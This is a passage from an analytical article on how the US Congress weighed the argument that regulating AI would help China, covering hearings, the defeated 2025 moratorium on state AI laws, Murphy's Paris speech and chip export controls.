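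Rubio also pointed out that a government can rely on AI even if it isn't the best. Officials in authoritarian countries often win promotion by telling leaders what they want to hear, so an AI system given their reports might advise that it was time to invade. Jensen had treated control of information as an opportunity for the United States, whereas Rubio feared that it could start a war. If both were right, proof that censorship makes Chinese AI worse would not be very reassuring.

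Warner accepted Rubio's point that the United States shouldn't disarm unilaterally, but he still wanted guardrails, much as Altman had in May. But when the senators turned to regulation itself, they and the witnesses talked about Europe. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked why the government should regulate AI when it already regulated the industries that used it. Ding agreed that regulating by sector was a good starting point and cited the European Union as a model. Rounds asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, about the European approach, and LeCun said European start-ups had opposed it.

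LeCun brought up Chinese rules only to explain why Meta doesn't operate in China. He said that China's regulations on users' privacy were incompatible with Meta's principles and that the Chinese government wants to control what information circulates.

Ding's best answer to the race objection did not depend on China. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat who thought the discussion dwelt too much on risk, asked him whether a country should want AI to spread as fast as possible. Ding replied that unsafe technology can spread quickly and then cause a backlash that leaves people using it less than they otherwise would. Sensible regulation might slow the use of AI in the short term but increase it in the long run.

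### Toner's note in the written record

The clearest example of a witness arguing that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States was Helen Toner's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework that included licences for companies developing high-risk AI.

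At the end of *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that people often treat the danger of losing to China as a "knock-down argument" against any regulation, but that this argument is much weaker than it first seems. After studying Chinese AI development, the regulations China was "already imposing" and its economic troubles, she concluded that China was "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

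This was the version of the argument that describes China as a slowed rival, and Toner cited the *Foreign Affairs* article in support. But she also wrote that targeted rules need not slow American innovation and could help it, so her case didn't depend entirely on China's problems.

She left the note out of her spoken opening, which Tech Policy Press transcribed, but any senator could read it because Blumenthal placed the witnesses' full statements in the record. The opening covered human-level AI and six policy proposals, including disclosure by developers, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. She said the proposals "would in no way impede further innovation". If so, Congress could adopt them without worrying about China. The note was more relevant to the licences that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted, because waiting for a licence could delay a developer.

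China still hadn't overtaken the United States by late 2026, so Toner's conclusion has held up. But DeepSeek's R1, released four months after she testified, showed that Chinese developers had come close despite the rules she cited.

Other witnesses answered the race objection without mentioning Chinese rules. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes a 2025 House hearing at which Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, called safety and speed conflicting values. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that if Congress left a vacuum, an accident would lead to "really, really extreme overregulation". His argument compared a modest American rule now with a harsh one later, so it didn't depend on what China required.

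### The moratorium on state AI laws

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, became the Senate's leading advocate of the objection that AI regulation would put the United States behind China. Before his party won control of the Commerce Committee, he had made that warning there about regulation backed by "Big Tech and the Radical Left," according to the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. But at the same session he praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bill against revenge and deepfake pornography, as a targeted solution to a real problem.

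On 8 May 2025, Cruz chaired a hearing with Altman, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reported that Cruz said China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the United States faced "a fork in the road". He described a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and the "command and control" approach he associated with Europe. He said the country couldn't let even "supposedly benign" regulation choke innovation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. He also called technical standards a "code word for regulation", according to IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*.

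At this hearing, Altman said that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Asked whether the government's standards institute, NIST, should set AI standards, he said "I don't think we need it", but added that it could be helpful. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, took this to mean no regulation at all.

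Altman's remark gave senators a natural opening to raise the compatibility version of the argument. Chinese companies had been vetting their chatbots before release for almost two years, and DeepSeek had just shaken the American stock market. A senator could have asked why a requirement that had not stopped DeepSeek would be disastrous for American companies. Altman could fairly have replied that the Chinese tests mostly concern forbidden content and that DeepSeek was following American companies' lead.

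Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws at the same hearing, and House Republicans put a ten-year version into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Gundani (2025), in *AI Regulation and Federalism*, writes that the moratorium was meant to make rules consistent, reduce legal fragmentation, and give Congress time to write a national framework. Supporters often also cited China. On 21 May, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on commerce, warned that heavy-handed regulation could cede American leadership in AI to China, according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*.

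Adam Thierer testified at the House hearing and compared the moratorium to a 2004 law that kept regulators from holding back commercial human spaceflight in its early years. He wrote that a pause on state rules would give the AI market time to grow and help American innovators "compete against China". According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce said that Europe "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. Heather was using Europe as an example of having only one regulator, whereas Cruz had used it as a warning against too much regulation.

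The House passed the bill the next day by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, later said that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no. The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* calls hers the first significant objection from a Republican member.

The Senate planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Its rules exclude provisions that don't affect the federal budget, and a ban on state AI laws has no obvious budgetary effect. Cruz's committee therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. Cruz said they introduced it that way because this version had a better chance of surviving (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, Privacy Daily,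 2025).

| Version | Length | Effect on states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Could not regulate AI | Passed the House with the rest of the bill |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June 2025 | 10 years | Would lose federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure if they kept regulating AI | Replaced in negotiations |
| Compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, late June 2025 | 5 years | The same condition, with exceptions for some laws on children and on artists' voices and likenesses | Blackburn withdrew her support |
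| Amendment by Blackburn and Senator Maria Cantwell, 1 July 2025 | None | No restriction | Passed 99–1 |

Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, complained that the funding condition held $42 billion in broadband money "hostage", according to the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Cruz repeatedly brought up China, warning of a "massive gift to communist China", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. He also attacked the politics of the state laws, saying that Colorado's law turned AI into "the left's DEI police".

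### What moved the vote

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without permission. Nashville's country music industry had championed the act. Cruz insisted that the moratorium wouldn't affect it because laws of general applicability were exempt. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said the moratorium's broad definitions still put the act at risk.

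Opposition from the states had grown by then. In his 3 June floor speech, *AI Civil Rights Act*, Merkley (2025) cited a letter against the moratorium from 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, and another from 40 state attorneys general. His examples of laws at risk included ones that could stop social media platforms from targeting teenage girls with advertisements for dangerous weight-loss drugs, or keep algorithms from wrongly denying medical care to older patients. He said the United States should remain the leader in AI but did not mention China.

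Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. A group of parents whose children had died from online harms made the same request. The group included Megan Garcia, the Florida mother who had sued Character.AI over her son's suicide. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

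On 27 June, The Texas Tribune (2025) named four Republican senators as the moratorium's most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the dissenters were concerned about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of state governments. Hawley asked whether the country would have any assistants, accountants or truck drivers left.

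Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on the five-year version of the moratorium, but Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday night. News From The States reported that she found the language unacceptable because it protected children less than the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill she had long promoted. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her office presented her amendment to remove the moratorium as protection for Tennessee's creators and children.

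The Senate voted on the moratorium after four in the morning on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium makes the opposition look broader than it was. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted for removal, only four Republicans had to join them. Had Blackburn kept to the deal, Hawley, Paul and Johnson would have needed one more. Jerry Moran of Kansas was expected to vote with them, though the shorter, softer compromise might have won over one of the four. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" and said that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. After the deal collapsed, senators had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose, and nearly all of them voted to remove it.

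In the last hours, it was mainly Blackburn's view of whether the text protected children and artists that changed. Competition with China was the same on Tuesday morning as on Sunday. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, report that supporters had argued a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China. This argument didn't outweigh the states' objections.

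Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, was undecided about the moratorium in June when she said that the United States shouldn't do anything "in any way, shape or form" that might keep it from winning the AI race with China. Because she was judging the moratorium by its effect on that race, the argument that China already regulates AI more strictly might have changed her vote. But she voted with almost everyone else after the deal had failed, so her vote doesn't show whether anyone persuaded her.

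### China's place in the aftermath

Cruz withdrew the compromise and listed those he said had "hated the moratorium". He named China first, then California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", but left out the Republican governors, legislators and attorneys general who had opposed it. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group backed by Meta, said American innovation would now be buried in red tape and "China will be the one that benefits", according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

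Tillis came closest to comparing the two countries' rules. He told The Dispatch after the vote that a patchwork of state rules would be a huge mistake because "in China, they're not doing this on a province level". He said the Communist Party would put its foot on the accelerator while Americans put water in their gas tank.

Tillis was broadly right that China doesn't leave chatbot rules to its provinces, but its national system requires companies to pass safety tests and wait for approval. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Tillis's comparison is a better argument for a single national law than for the moratorium, which he voted to keep.

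The argument that China already regulates AI more strictly had entered the debate from outside the Senate, when eight state legislators and Gary Marcus used it to oppose barring states from making AI policy. But Blackburn, Sanders and the other leading opponents gave reasons related to children, artists, jobs and the powers of the states.

Senators defending state AI laws probably didn't need the argument. A senator can say that a law on cloned voices protects singers without explaining how the Cyberspace Administration of China regulates chatbots. Saying that China regulates AI strictly can also sound like a call to copy China, which would be awkward for a Republican from Tennessee. The argument doesn't require anyone to admire Chinese rules, but explaining that takes longer than saying that states should protect children.

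Vice President J.D. Vance had raised a version of the race objection that was harder to answer. In a *New York Times* interview that May, which The Dispatch quotes, he asked what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't, and feared that Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Pointing to Chinese filing rules wouldn't have reassured him, because they don't require companies to pause training. But few of the state laws at stake in the moratorium would have required a pause either.

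### Murphy's speech in Paris

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, argued more directly than most of his colleagues against the objection that regulation would help China win the AI race. In a 2025 op-ed reported by Axios, he called it a "fraud" that companies spread for profit. He had met AI companies and investors in Silicon Valley that March, and an aide said their message was that everything was worth it to beat China. Murphy had also watched Altman and others embrace regulation, then drop their support after Trump returned to office.

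In a speech at the Paris Institute of Political Studies the same year, Murphy said that China was not trying to win by leaving its industry unregulated. He said China was probably hoping that Americans and Europeans would serve as "guinea pigs for the AI revolution", "because they aren't doing that". He acknowledged that China's attempts at regulation had been "lighter than the EU". The quotations come from *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*, a release from Senator Chris Murphy's office.

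He conceded more than he needed to. Europe's AI Act covers more uses of AI than China's rules do, but it doesn't require a company to get a general-purpose chatbot approved before offering it to the public. China is stricter than both Europe and the United States on when duties apply, which matters most in a race.

Murphy also said that China would be glad to see job losses, fake audio and video, and young people turning to "robot friends" in the United States. The evidence that China restrains these harms at home is uneven. It already had binding rules on deepfakes, but its rules on AI companions came only after his speech. He also said that Beijing was more thoughtful than Washington about controlling job losses, which China's binding AI rules barely address.

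Murphy answered Cruz's warning about a gift to China by saying that "Regulating AI isn't a gift to China." He argued that unregulated AI would damage the American economy and culture, and that this would make the United States a weaker rival to China. If he is right, the United States should regulate AI whether or not China does. He therefore used Chinese regulation mainly to correct a false picture of China.

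### Later attempts at pre-emption

Cruz said in July 2025 that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back, though he didn't know in what form. That September he asked Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, why California's and Colorado's laws threatened AI in the United States. Kratsios said that a patchwork of state rules is "anti-innovation" and gives more power to large companies with "armies of lawyers". The exchange appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

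Around the same time, Cruz said that the country that wins the race will see its values reflected in AI. If China won, AI would become "a tool for global surveillance and control", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*. Cruz concluded that the states should be kept from writing AI rules. Schumer had started from much the same fear in 2023 but concluded that Congress should write rules quickly. At the 2023 intelligence hearing, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, had argued that building AI that respected rights and free speech had much less to do with a race against China than with how carefully Americans introduced it.

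Supporters of pre-emption tried again in late 2025 but failed to get it into the annual defence authorization bill. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company* reported that Hawley welcomed the news. He agreed that Congress should create one standard and suggested starting with "banning chat bots for minors". This would go further than China's companion rules, which don't keep minors off chatbots altogether. A single national standard could therefore be stricter than the state laws the industry wants to override.

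Some Republicans wanted to negotiate a federal law first. Rounds, who had opposed a pause in 2023, told The Dispatch that he was trying to bring the interested parties together on a package that included protection for patents and copyrights. He said that "Everybody wins" if people agree on a single policy in advance. Martin Heinrich, the New Mexico Democrat who worked with him on AI, saw little interest among Republicans in any guardrails.

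Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding them. Lori Trahan's reported rewrite of the leading House bill would leave the stronger state laws in place.

The strictness argument is only indirectly relevant to pre-emption, which is about whether Washington or the states should write the rules, because someone who accepts that China regulates strictly could favour either. It becomes directly relevant when members debate what a federal law should require, or when they propose to override state laws without replacing them, as they did in 2025.

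### Chips instead of Chinese rules

Congress has also developed another reply to the race objection, which is to use American controls to hold China back. At a Senate Foreign Relations hearing in December 2025, Chhabra, who considers chips the decisive factor, said that the Biden administration hadn't acted decisively or quickly enough to protect the American lead. He said that Anthropic had stopped selling that September to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted countries.

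Members of both parties agreed with him about chips. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called denying Beijing access to the best chips "essential" and planned to introduce the Safe Chips Act with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, according to MeriTalk. The bill would write the Trump administration's then-current limits on chip sales to China into law for 30 months.

The hearings in 2026 continued in this direction. Feith, Chan and Lohn testified mainly about chips, investment and the ways Chinese companies obtain American technology. Toner returned to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026 for a hearing called "Stealth Stealing", where she explained distillation and why it matters to competition between the two countries, according to CSET (2026). She also advised senators on how to protect the American advantage, having told them in 2024 that China was far from overtaking the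 United States.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June 2026, chairman Tim Scott said that the United States must strengthen its economy with AI while keeping rivals such as China from gaining a strategic advantage (IANS, *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could "no longer be a bystander" as the risks of AI grew and millions more American chips went to China. The report in New Kerala (2026) describes limiting China's access to advanced American AI as a rare area of agreement between the parties.

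Warren's position resembles the slowed-rival version of the argument, except that it relies on American export controls to slow China. This is easier for members of Congress to argue for, because they can tighten export controls themselves but have no control over the CAC, and they don't have to explain Chinese law to voters. But legislators who want stricter AI rules then also have to win an argument over chip sales against Nvidia and sometimes the White House.

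### The order Trump delayed

The race objection had its clearest success at the White House, where Trump delayed for two weeks before signing his June 2026 order on testing frontier models. He said publicly that he was protecting the American lead over China. It isn't clear whether the same worry also shortened the tests from 90 days to 30. Companies had commercial reasons to want a shorter period, and a president who agreed with them could have cited China as the reason.

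The strictness argument came too late to affect Trump's decision, because Sheehan published his account of China's progress under heavy regulation the day after Trump signed the order. The account was relevant because Trump had hesitated over a voluntary test while Chinese companies were subject to a compulsory one. But Sheehan could only affect what people thought of the order and of any binding law that might follow.

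### Heard, answered or decisive?

The strictness argument received little attention in Congress. Toner put it in the written record, and a few senators heard parts of it from Jensen and Ding. Murphy made the fullest case for it of any sitting senator, but did so in a lecture hall in Paris. A member who attended the main AI hearings and listened to the opening statements could easily have concluded that China's only AI rules concerned censorship.

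Few opponents in Congress answered the argument. Rubio's worry about military AI is a good reply, but he raised it as a separate question. Cruz and Tillis described China as a competitor moving fast on AI, but didn't explain how that fitted with its approval procedure for chatbots. The more serious objections, that China's rules are mainly about political speech and that Party leaders could waive them, have come mostly from analysts outside Congress.

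The argument wasn't decisive in any of these episodes. The 99–1 vote is only weak evidence that senators rejected the race objection, since Cruz was one of the 99. Most of them probably still believed that overregulation would help China, but they voted to keep the state laws because the moratorium had lost the votes it needed over concerns about children, artists and the powers of the states.
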